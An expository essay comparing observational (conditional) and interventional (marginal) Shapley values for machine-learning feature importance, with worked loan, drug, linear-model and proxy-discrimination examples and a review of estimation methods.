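# Observational and interventional readings of feature importance

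## Observing a feature and setting it

Feature importance measures how much one input of a machine-learning model matters to the model's output. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model may want this measure to learn why, and a cancer biologist may want it to find the genes that govern the response to a drug. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) take these two people as typical users and argue that they would need different scores even if the data and the model were the same.

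A feature's importance score can have either of two meanings. The observational reading defines importance as the change in the output that one should expect on learning the feature's value. The interventional reading defines it as the change in the output when somebody sets the feature to a value, regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. The two readings give the same number if the features are statistically independent, but the numbers can differ widely if the features are correlated, as income and address are.

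### Models, logits and attributions

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of feature values and returns one number. In a classifier, that number is usually a logit, the model's score for an answer before conversion to a probability. With two answers, the logit is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, +1 to about 73%, and −1 to about 27%; each extra unit multiplies the odds by roughly 2.7. A classifier with many classes computes one logit for each class, and f is the logit of the class in question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, uses the same convention.

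An attribution is a number that credits a feature with part of the model's output. Most methods give every feature an attribution and make the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, the value or distribution used for comparison. The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x1·x2 and the input (1, 1), where f is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets a credit of 1/2, since changing only one of them leaves f at 0. Against the baseline (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because it is the only one that changes.

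So part of the disagreement among methods comes from unstated comparisons. The disagreement is considerable. The same survey cites work by Krishna and colleagues on six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Another part comes from the word "important". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate its meanings by asking what it would take for a feature not to matter at all. Their answers include the following:

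- the feature is statistically independent of the outcome
- it adds no information about the outcome to someone who already knows all the other features
- the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it
- the function f never changes when only this input changes
- intervening on the feature leaves the distribution of the outcome as it was.

A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses and highly relevant in another. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, asking which of two importance methods is better is therefore meaningless unless both measure relevance in the same sense.

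### Conditioning, intervening and confounding

The difference between observing a value and setting it is older than the explanation of machine-learning models, and easier to see outside it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, start from the fact that ice cream sales and violent crime rise together. Both are more common in hot weather. A causal graph is a drawing with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and here it needs only two arrows:

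temperature → ice cream sales
temperature → crime

Conditioning on ice cream sales means looking only at the days when sales had a certain value. Days with high sales are mostly hot, so the average crime rate over those days is high. This kind of average, taken over the cases where the known features have the given values, is a conditional expectation, E[Y | X = x]. Conditioning narrows the set of cases we consider, and therefore what we should believe about them, without changing anything in the world.

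Intervening on a feature means fixing its value. Suppose a city shuts every ice cream shop. Sales are now zero on hot and cold days alike, so temperature no longer influences them, and the arrow from temperature to sales disappears from the graph. The arrow from temperature to crime stays, and closing the shops does not reduce crime. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this kind of intervention as do(X = x), which means setting X to x, deleting every arrow that points into X, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y in the altered system.

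Temperature is a confounder in this example, a common cause that makes two variables move together. Confounding can suggest an effect where there is none, and it can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. The same chapter gives figures for 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Among the men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it; among the women, 73% and 69%, so the drug looks helpful for both. But three quarters of the people who took it were women, who recovered less often with or without it, so the overall recovery rate was about 78% with the drug and about 83% without it. If we know that a patient took the drug, we should therefore estimate their chance of recovery at about five percentage points lower than if we know they did not. Yet giving the drug to everyone rather than to no one would raise the recovery rate by five points, from 78.2% to 83.2%.

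The calculation behind those last two figures is the adjustment formula:

$$P(Y=y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here Z is the patient's sex. One finds the recovery rate for men and for women separately, then averages the two using the share of men and women in the whole population. Conditioning differs only in using their share among the people who took the drug. But the data alone do not show that sex is the right variable to average over; that requires the causal graph. Pearl (2018) argues more generally in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that passive observation alone is never enough to establish what an intervention would do, however large the data set.

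A model is easier to experiment on than a patient, because anyone with access to the model can enter any values and read the output.

### A loan model that ignores income

Fiddler Labs' post *Causality in Model Explanations and in the Real World* describes a credit model that relies only on the applicant's postcode, in a population where income is correlated with postcode. For a numerical example, let the postcode group X1 and the income group X2 each be 0 or 1, with 1 for the higher income. Each value has probability 1/2, and the two features agree for 90% of applicants. The model's logit for "will repay" is −1 + 2·X1.

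| Postcode group X1 | Income group X2 | Share of applicants | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | −1 |

Suppose first that we observe X2 = 1. Only the rows with a high income remain, and nine tenths of those applicants live in postcode group 1. The expected logit is 0.9·(+1) + 0.1·(−1) = 0.8. For X2 = 0, the corresponding sum is −0.8, so the difference is 1.6.

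Setting X2 instead means overwriting the income entry that goes into the model for every applicant and leaving the postcode entry as it is. Half the applicants still have postcode group 1, so the expected logit under do(X2 = 1) is 0.5·(+1) + 0.5·(−1) = 0. It is also 0 under do(X2 = 0), so the difference is 0. An average that fixes some inputs and draws the rest without regard to the fixed values is a marginal expectation. It is the right way to compute the effect of an intervention on the model if the inputs count as the causes of the output, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

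| | Expected logit at 1 | Expected logit at 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing income X2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Setting income X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observing postcode X1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Setting postcode X1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The observational and interventional readings give the same result for the postcode. An applicant's postcode provides some information about their income, but the logit does not depend on income, so this information does not change the expected logit.

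The figure of 1.6 is for a person who knows an applicant's income, does not know the postcode, and wants to guess the model's score. It is also the figure for an auditor who wants to know whether people with high and low incomes get different scores on average. They do, and by a wide margin. The figure of 0 is for a person who wants to know what the income entry does to the score. An applicant who had understated their income on the form, and who took 1.6 as a reason to correct it, would get exactly the same logit as before. (A real pay rise might let the applicant move to another postcode, but that would be an intervention on the applicant's life rather than on one entry in the form.)

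Neither figure measures income's effect on repayment, since both were calculated from the shares of applicants and the formula for the logit, without any repayment records. Income might be the main reason people repay even if the bank's model leaves it out, or it might make no difference to repayment. Fiddler Labs similarly note that changing the postcode may change the model's prediction even if the postcode has no causal bearing on the model's task. Computing the score from real outcomes would not establish a causal effect either. *xplainfi*, a package for the statistical language R, compares predictions with outcomes, but its description, *xplainfi* (2026), still warns that feature importance does not imply a causal effect of the feature on the outcome.

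Whether income is important to the model's logit depends on which standard from Raskutti and colleagues' list we use. Income matters by the standard of plain association, because it is associated with the logit. It does not matter by two other standards, because it adds no information about the logit for someone who knows the postcode, and changing only income never changes f. The table does not show whether a better model of repayment would use income or whether income causes repayment, because the outcome in those questions is repayment, not the logit.

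### The Shapley value and the choice it leaves open

The loan model is simple enough for a direct comparison of averages. In most models, a feature's contribution depends on which other features are already included, as it did in f = x1·x2, so dividing the credit requires a rule. The most popular rule is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game, and feature attribution treats the features as the players.

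The rule needs a value function v, which gives an output value v(S) to each subset S of features treated as known or set. For a set N of n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what feature i adds when the features in S are already present. The fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in v when i is added, over all the orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

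Shapley justified the rule by proving that it is the only one that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal credit, a player who never changes v gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's credits from the two games add too.

Suppose an applicant has X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, which gives a logit of +1. Two features can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of 1/2. With neither feature in place, v is the average logit, 0. With both features, or with the postcode alone, v is 1. With income alone, v depends on which expectation one chooses, and is 0.8 under the conditional expectation and 0 under the marginal expectation.

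| | v from conditional expectations | v from marginal expectations |
|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 0 | 0 |
| v(postcode) | 1 | 1 |
| v(income) | 0.8 | 0 |
| v(postcode, income) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of postcode | ½·(1 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 | ½·(1 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0) = 1 |
| Shapley value of income | ½·(0.8 − 0) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.4 | ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0 |

Both columns are calculated correctly from the formula and add up to 1, as they should. But the conditional column gives income two fifths of the credit for the score, even though income played no part in it. For an applicant from the same postcode group with a low income, the conditional values are 1.4 for postcode and −0.4 for income, so an explanation based on them would suggest that the low income counted against the applicant.

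The size of that credit depends only on the correlation. Income's conditional Shapley value would be 0 if postcode and income were independent, and 0.5, half of the total, if they always agreed. Janzing and colleagues analyze the case of perfect agreement, using a model that returns X1, and conclude that the conditional expectation is the wrong value function. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from a similar example in which a hidden common cause drives both features.

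Shapley's proof takes v as given, so an argument for defining v with the conditional expectation rather than the marginal one, or the reverse, has to come from somewhere else. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list so many ways of choosing v that they call the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. That seems a little too strong, because the result does rule out other ways of dividing the credit for a given v.

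The choice is also easy to miss in practice. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, compare what several methods are said to compute with what their algorithms actually compute. KernelSHAP, a widely used method that works with any model, is defined in terms of conditional expectations, but its algorithm draws the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, which yields marginal expectations. Usage still varied in 2026. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a common tool for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default. To tell which version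 a published Shapley value for income is, a reader has to check which software produced it and with which setting.

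## The observational reading: what a feature's value tells us about the output

The observational reading uses the conditional expectation as its value function. For a subset S of the features,

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Here x is the case to explain, X is a case drawn at random from the population, and the subscript S picks out the features in S.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat v(S) as a guess at the model's output for an applicant, made by someone who knows the model and the population but only the applicant's features in S. The guess is the conditional expectation of the output given those features, which has the smallest expected squared error. It equals the average output when no features are known and f(x) when all of them are. A feature's observational Shapley value is the change in the guess from learning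 that feature, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be learned.

This definition does not mention how f computes its output. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* accordingly treats the conditional and marginal versions as different quantities, rather than as better and worse estimates of the same one. The conditional version measures how much information a feature carries about the prediction, given the joint distribution of features in the population.

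### How correlation spreads credit

Chen and colleagues use the linear model f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and the input (1, 1, 1). Each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let x1 be independent of x2 and x3, which have correlation r.

The first feature is easy. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the guess by 1, whatever else the guesser knows, so its Shapley value is 1. Learning that x2 = 1 has two effects. It adds 2 directly, and it raises the expected value of x3 from 0 to r, which adds another 3r. Leaving out x1, the value function is:

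| Known features | Expected value of 2·x2 + 3·x3 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x2 | 2 + 3r |
| x3 | 3 + 2r |
| x2 and x3 | 5 |

Each feature comes before the other in half of the orders, so

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(2+3r) + \tfrac12\bigl[5-(3+2r)\bigr] = 2 + \tfrac{r}{2}$$

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac12(3+2r) + \tfrac12\bigl[5-(2+3r)\bigr] = 3 - \tfrac{r}{2}$$

When the guesser learns x2 first, x2 gets credit for 3r that comes through x3. When they learn x2 second, it loses the 2r that they had already inferred from x3. On average, x2 gains r/2 and x3 loses the same amount.

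| Correlation r | Credit of x2 | Credit of x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| approaching 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The marginal version gives 2 and 3 in every row, because in a linear model it is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The conditional scores reflect the coefficients less and less as r grows, which is reasonable because observation gives less information about each coefficient separately. If x2 and x3 were always equal, 2·x2 + 3·x3 would give the same output as 4·x2 + x3 for every case in the population, and nobody could tell the two formulas apart by observing cases.

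A negative correlation moves the scores further apart instead. At r = −0.5 they are 1.75 and 3.25, because learning that x2 = 1 makes a low value of x3 more likely.

For any coefficients b2 and b3, the same calculation gives x2 a credit of b2 + (r/2)(b3 − b2) at this input. If b2 = 0, the credit is r·b3/2, which is nonzero whenever r and b3 are both nonzero. For example, with f = 3·x3 and r = 0.8, x2 gets 1.2 of the 3 units of credit although it does not appear in the formula.

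### Realistic inputs and information about the data

One argument for the conditional expectation is that it averages only over cases that can occur, while the marginal expectation may also include impossible ones. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, where drawing the missing features independently of the known ones can produce a person who is both never married and a husband.

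Aas and colleagues warn that treating dependent features as independent may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. The warning is correct if the conditional score is what we want. But they measure error as distance from the conditional Shapley value, so their experiments cannot establish that it is the right target. In the linear example above, they would count the marginal scores of 2 and 3 as errors whenever r is not 0, even though those scores are exactly right for someone who wants to know the model's coefficients.

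Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer an argument that does not assume the conclusion in this way. Two models that give the same outputs everywhere on the data manifold, the region of input space where real cases lie, always get the same conditional scores, because the conditional expectation uses only their outputs in that region. Their marginal scores can differ.

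They also show what the scores become for a very good model. Suppose f(x) is the model's probability for an outcome y, and suppose the model is perfect, so that f(x) = p(y | x). Averaging p(y | x) over the unknown features, given the known ones, leaves

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

For a perfect model, a feature's conditional Shapley value measures how well the feature predicts the outcome, so any other perfect model would give the same value.

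To test this on an imperfect model, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on survey data about drug use. The forest predicted whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, each recording use of another drug, and its accuracy was 82.2%. With so few yes-or-no features, they could estimate every conditional expectation by looking up matching people. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated each feature's average contribution to accuracy across those forests. These contributions agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, but not with its marginal scores or with the scores from the version of TreeSHAP that follows the paths through the trees.

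The observational reading is well suited to someone who wants to learn about the world, such as the cancer biologist, because it avoids the need to train a thousand models and its answer depends less on which of several equally good models the training happened to produce. This weaker dependence on the particular model is a defect for an engineer who wants to know which of two equivalent programs reads a forbidden field.

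### Proxies and indirect influence

The other main argument for the observational reading concerns discrimination. In redlining, a lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses postcodes, which in a segregated city carry much of the same information. Changing only the race entry does not change the decision, because the lender does not use that entry. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) calls the effect of such a change direct influence. Race has an indirect influence if it affects the decision through related features, which are called proxies.

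Their method for measuring indirect influence removes a feature's information from the whole data set. Suppose the feature is sex and another input is hours worked. The procedure shifts the distributions of hours for men and women to a common distribution halfway between them. A woman at the 30th percentile for women gets the value midway between the 30th percentiles for women and men. Afterwards, hours worked can no longer be used to predict a person's sex, but people keep their rank within their own group. After treating every other feature in the same way, the auditor runs the unchanged model on the edited data. The drop in accuracy measures the combined direct and indirect influence of sex.

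Adler and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 6,000 items in two classes. Feature A was the item's row number, B was twice A, and C was the negative of A, so any one of the three determined the class. A decision tree trained on the data used only A. The table compares the tree's accuracy after their procedure with its accuracy under an earlier method by Henelius and colleagues, which randomizes features without removing their information from the proxies.

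| Feature | Accuracy after randomizing | Accuracy after removing its information |
|---|---|---|
| A (used by the tree) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B = 2A | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C = −A | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random number | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Guessing would achieve an accuracy of 0.50. The earlier method correctly singles out the feature in the tree. The newer one correctly finds that B and C carry the same information. In census data, where one column gives education in words and another as a number, the newer method scored both columns 0.65, while the earlier one scored them 0.98 and 0.92.

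Adler and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, and their procedure intervenes on the data by overwriting the proxies. But Kumar and colleagues see the same principle in both approaches, which is that a feature matters to the extent that one can predict it from the others, or the others from it. If a person's sex helps to predict the features that the guesser does not yet know, then learning it changes the guess, and sex gets credit. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot guarantee that it removes all of the influence, because it treats the other features one at a time and two features might reveal a person's sex only in combination.

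To test the conditional Shapley value, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records of about 49,000 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in the output when the sex entry was switched. The altered network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but its conditional value stayed close to that of the original network.

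The marginal score was zero, as expected, because the penalty targeted almost exactly what that score measures. The zero was also correct, since the sex entry no longer affected the network's predictions. But nearly all of those predictions were the same as before, so a regulator would have been wrong to take the zero as evidence that the network had stopped treating men and women differently. The conditional score would have prevented that mistake.

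A high conditional score for sex does not prove that the model has found a way to reconstruct sex. A model that used only hours worked would give the same kind of result if men and women worked different hours, and whether that is unfair is a separate question. Other methods can also find such patterns. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can identify proxies, and in the previous section's loan model, the average logits of the two income groups were enough.

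### A mortality model that leaves out body mass index

Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a medical model. They took records of 25,535 people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) for 1999 to 2014 and trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, an income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Its AUC on test data was 0.772, so it ranked a randomly chosen person who died above a randomly chosen survivor about 77% of the time. The data also included body mass index, which the model did not use.

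Body mass index gets no credit under the interventional reading, but it gets some under the observational reading because it is correlated with features that the model does use, probably waist circumference in particular. This is the b2 = 0 case from the linear example, with more features.

As with income in the loan model, this credit measures how much the information helps someone guess the prediction, so it is not a reason for a patient to lose weight.

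Chen and colleagues also calculated the observational scores with body mass index left off the list of features to explain. The model, the people and the predictions were the same, but the four remaining features had relatively more importance than when body mass index was listed. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable because the scores have a fixed total, so any share assigned to body mass index leaves less for the other features.

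### Scores that depend on the list of features

Kumar and colleagues base an objection on this dependence, using a feature that is an exact copy of another. To illustrate, let A and B be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the model be f = xA·xB. We want to explain the case (1, 1), where f is 1.

A guesser who knows neither flip expects 1/4, because both flips are 1 in a quarter of cases. Learning that either flip is 1 raises the guess to 1/2, and learning that both are 1 raises it to 1. The first feature revealed therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds 1/2. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so each adds 3/8 on average.

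If we add a feature C that always equals B, the model's outputs do not change. But C now takes part in the orderings, and whichever of B and C comes later adds nothing, because the guesser already has its information. A comes first in a third of the orderings, where it adds 1/4. In the other two thirds, at least one of B and C comes before A, and A adds 1/2. A's average is therefore 1/3·1/4 + 2/3·1/2 = 5/12. The three scores must add up to 3/4, so B and C split the remaining 1/3 equally and get 1/6 each.

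| | A and B listed | A, B and C listed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of A | 3/8 | 5/12 |
| Credit of B | 3/8 | 1/6 |
| Credit of C | not listed | 1/6 |

B's credit has fallen by more than half, and A is now two and a half times as important as B, although A, B and the model have not changed. With ten identical versions of B on the list, A would get about 0.48 and each version less than 0.03. Kumar and colleagues imagine that B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly. Two fairness auditors examining effectively the same function would then report different numbers for B if only one of them had listed C.

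Adding up the scores of related features, as Aas and colleagues suggest for presenting results, helps only partly, because B and C together still have 1/3 rather than 3/8. Treating B and C as a single player from the start restores 3/8, but this requires deciding which features belong together, and most real features are neither exact copies nor independent.

Frye, Rowat and Feige propose a different remedy, which drops the condition that interchangeable features get equal credit. If B is known to cause C, they count only the orders in which B comes before C. C always comes after B, so it adds nothing and gets 0. If the remaining orders have equal weight, as in the standard version of the proposal, A and B do not recover their original scores, although Kumar and colleagues write that they would. The three orders are ABC, BAC and BCA. A is first in only one of them, so it still gets 5/12,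 and B gets 1/3. They would get 3/8 each only if ABC had a weight of 1/2 and the other two orders shared the rest.

The remedy also makes the scores depend on the analyst's causal beliefs. In an experiment on census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige found that sex had a fairly small score when they weighted all feature orders equally, as is usual, but the largest score when they put age, sex, native country and race before all the other features. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

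The objection shows that we can't quote "the importance of B" without saying which other features are included. It does not show that conditional expectations are wrong, since v(S) is the best guess for someone who knows S in each version of the example. An observational Shapley value describes how informative a feature is among a particular list of other features, so a report that omits the list is incomplete. For the same reason, a threshold such as "no sensitive feature may exceed 0.2" is easy to evade by adding columns.

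### Estimating the conditional expectations

In the loan table and the coin example, we could read all the conditional expectations off a few cells. This is much harder with real data. A model with d features has 2^d feature subsets, each with its own conditional distribution, so there are 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. If the features are continuous, usually no other case in the data matches x exactly on even one of them.

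*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reviews two broad approaches that statisticians have developed. The first, Monte Carlo estimation, draws many plausible sets of values for the unknown features given the known ones, runs the model on each completed case, and averages the outputs. Monte Carlo methods differ in how they draw the values.

- The independence method ignores the known features altogether.
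- Empirical methods use training cases that resemble x on the known features. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), for instance, takes the nearest neighbors of x, measuring distance on those features only.
- Parametric methods assume a family of distributions, such as the multivariate normal, and derive the conditional distribution from a formula.
- Generative methods train a flexible model, such as a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to produce new cases like those in the data), to fill in the gaps.

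The independence method is the one that KernelSHAP uses, and what it yields is really the marginal expectation.

The second approach is regression. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest squared error, so one can train a second model to predict f(x) from the features in S alone and use its predictions as v(S). The target is the first model's output, not the real outcome. The second model can be a separate regression for each subset, which is accurate but slow, or a single surrogate that accepts any subset, with markers for the missing features.

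Frye and colleagues compared a generative method with a surrogate. The true v(S) is unknown for most data, but it has the lowest possible prediction error, so a lower error means a better estimate. On the drug data, where they could calculate the lowest possible error, it was 0.0436. The error was 0.0441 for the surrogate, 0.0536 for the generative method, and 0.0634 when the unknown features were drawn independently. On images of handwritten digits, the surrogate's error was less than half that of the generative method, and it needed about a tenth as many runs of the model. However, each new model needs a new surrogate, whereas a generative method is trained once on the data and can be used to explain many models.

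No method is best in every case. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends parametric methods when one can specify the data distribution almost correctly. It also notes that regression methods are often slow to train but then produce explanations quickly, while Monte Carlo methods are the reverse.

TabPFN, a newer option, removes most of the training time. It is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new table as context and makes predictions without further training, so one can apply it to each subset of features in turn. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tested it in simulations with eight normally distributed features and on five real data sets. TabPFN gave the best results in most cases, and where tree-based methods were better,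 the difference was small and TabPFN was much faster. Parametric methods did better in the normal simulations, where they assumed the right distribution, but their performance fell notably when the data came from a different one. The study used only data sets with few enough features to evaluate every subset, so it provides little evidence about models with hundreds of inputs.

All of these methods return an estimate, and most software doesn't report how large its error might be. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that the R package *shapr*, which Aas and colleagues introduced for conditional Shapley values, provides no confidence intervals with established guarantees. The paper proposes a method that does, for a feature's overall importance across a population. The method models the dependence among features with a copula, a function that describes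 how variables move together separately from how each one is distributed. If the chosen family of copulas does not contain the true one, the interval centers on the wrong value. The paper proves an upper limit on the resulting error that grows with the square root of the mismatch between the two. In a simulation with 500 cases, the method's 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time. But the features in that simulation were independent, so the conditional and marginal versions coincided and the simulation did not test how well the copula captures dependence.

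## The interventional reading: what setting an input does to the output

The interventional reading uses the marginal expectation as its value function:

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here S̄ stands for the features outside S. To estimate v(S), an analyst keeps the case's own values for the features in S, copies the values for S̄ from a randomly chosen row of the data, runs the model on the result, and averages the outputs over many such rows. The analyst does not need to know how the features depend on one another, and so avoids most of the work of estimating conditional expectations.

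This makes the marginal expectation convenient, and Janzing and colleagues argue that it is also the right quantity for explaining a model's output.

### Inputs as causes of the output

Their argument starts from the claim that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, meaning the number the algorithm returns rather than the outcome it is used to predict. In the world, causation may run from the outcome to the inputs. For example, a disease causes symptoms, but a program's diagnosis still depends on the symptoms that someone typed in.

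The next step is to distinguish an input from the real-world feature that it records. An applicant has a real income, and the form has an income entry. The two are normally equal, but a typing error can make them differ, and so can a tester who overwrites the entry. For the loan model, the causal graph is:

real postcode → postcode entry → output
real income → income entry → output

Real postcode and real income may be correlated, but whatever the reason, there is no arrow between the two entries. Setting the income entry therefore deletes only the arrow from real income to that entry, and the distribution of the postcode entry stays the same. (This would fail in software that computes one input from another, such as a debt-to-income ratio from the income entry.) This reasoning covers only the entries in a form, not what else would change if the applicant's real income changed.

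The formula now follows. For a model with three inputs and output Y,

$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \sum_{x_2, x_3} f(x_1, x_2, x_3)\,P(x_2, x_3)$$

This is the adjustment formula from the drug example, with the other two inputs in place of the patient's sex. In the drug example, the data could not show which variable to average over. Here we know the graph, because people built the system. A hidden common cause of the inputs does no harm, since it can reach the output only through the entries. The observational version would use P(x2, x3 | x1) instead of P(x2, x3). For any set T of inputs, the same reasoning gives

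$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

which is the marginal expectation.

Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions, which studies rarely state, about how the data arose. This is true of claims about real-world outcomes such as repayment or disease, but for the effect on a program's output, Janzing and colleagues need only assume that the inputs cause the output.

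Their conclusion also depends on the premise that an attribution should credit an input with the effect of setting it. The premise is natural given how they describe the task, which is to find how far each input is "responsible" for the output. But someone who wants to guess the model's score from partial information can accept every step of the derivation and still use the conditional expectation. The derivation proves which expectation measures the effect of an intervention, but people who ask about importance may not be asking about interventions.

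### Why the Shapley axioms allow both answers

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model f = x1 and a second feature that always equals the first. Both features are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the two features.

| | v from conditional expectations | v from marginal expectations |
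|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(x1) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x2) | 1 | 1/2 |
| v(x1, x2) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Setting x2 to 1 does not change the distribution of x1, so the marginal expectation of the output stays at 1/2, whereas learning that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, which raises the conditional expectation from 1/2 to 1.

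The credit of 1/4 for x2 in the conditional column is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who never changes v gets nothing, because x2 does change v there. Shapley's conditions also require this credit. Adding x1 has the same effect on v as adding x2, so the two must get equal credit, and their credits must add up to 1/2. Frye and colleagues, in their paper on asymmetric Shapley values, describe the equal-credit condition as applying to features that are "identically informative" of the prediction, as x1 and x2 are. In the marginal column, x2 never changes v, so it must get 0. For each value function, the conditions permit only one pair of credits.

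The confusion arises because "dummy" refers to two different requirements. The usual one, given in *The Explanation Game* (2019), is that a player gets nothing if adding it never changes the payoff function v. Sundararajan and Najmi propose an axiom called Dummy, under which a feature gets nothing if changing it alone never changes the model f, whatever the values of the other features. The model f = x1 ignores x2, so the conditional answer violates Dummy by giving x2 credit, even though it satisfies the requirement on v.

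Marginal Shapley values always satisfy Dummy. If f ignores feature i, its output is the same whether we fix i at the case's own value or copy it from another row. So v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and i gets a value of 0.

One can also write the axiom to cover the data as well as the model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) includes a version in which a feature must get zero credit if neither the model's output nor the probability density of the data depends on it. In the example, changing only x2 turns a common case into an impossible one, so the density depends on x2, and this version does not require x2 to get zero credit.

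Dummy therefore cannot settle the dispute for someone who does not already lean toward the interventional reading. It requires that a feature have no importance if setting it has no effect, which is close to the definition of the interventional reading. The axiom does identify the drawback of the observational reading precisely: a positive score is not evidence that the model uses the feature.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. If an analyst estimates conditional expectations by looking up matching cases, and no two applicants in the file have exactly the same income, then income alone identifies one applicant, and v(income) is that applicant's actual score. If the same is true of every other feature, the first feature in any order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives each of n features 1/n of the credit,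 including those that the model ignores. The estimators in the previous section avoid this extreme by making assumptions about the distribution, so the Shapley values depend on those assumptions.

Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections applies to both expectations. Take f = x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. Suppose x1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x2 is 2 in 50%. For the case (2, 2), x1 gets 0.1 and x2 gets 0.5, although f treats them alike. They see this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that x2 contributes more to the output's distance from its average because x2 is farther from its own average of 1.5 than x1 is from its average of 1.9. The reply is convincing as long as the population average is the baseline. Each feature would get 1 if the baseline were fixed at (1, 1).

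### Tests against a known linear model

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, using linear models so that they could state a correct answer in advance. For such a model, the output's distance from its average splits into one term per feature:

$$f(x) - E[f(X)] = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(x_j - E[X_j])$$

They took each term, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, as the true attribution and measured how much the two kinds of Shapley value differed from it.

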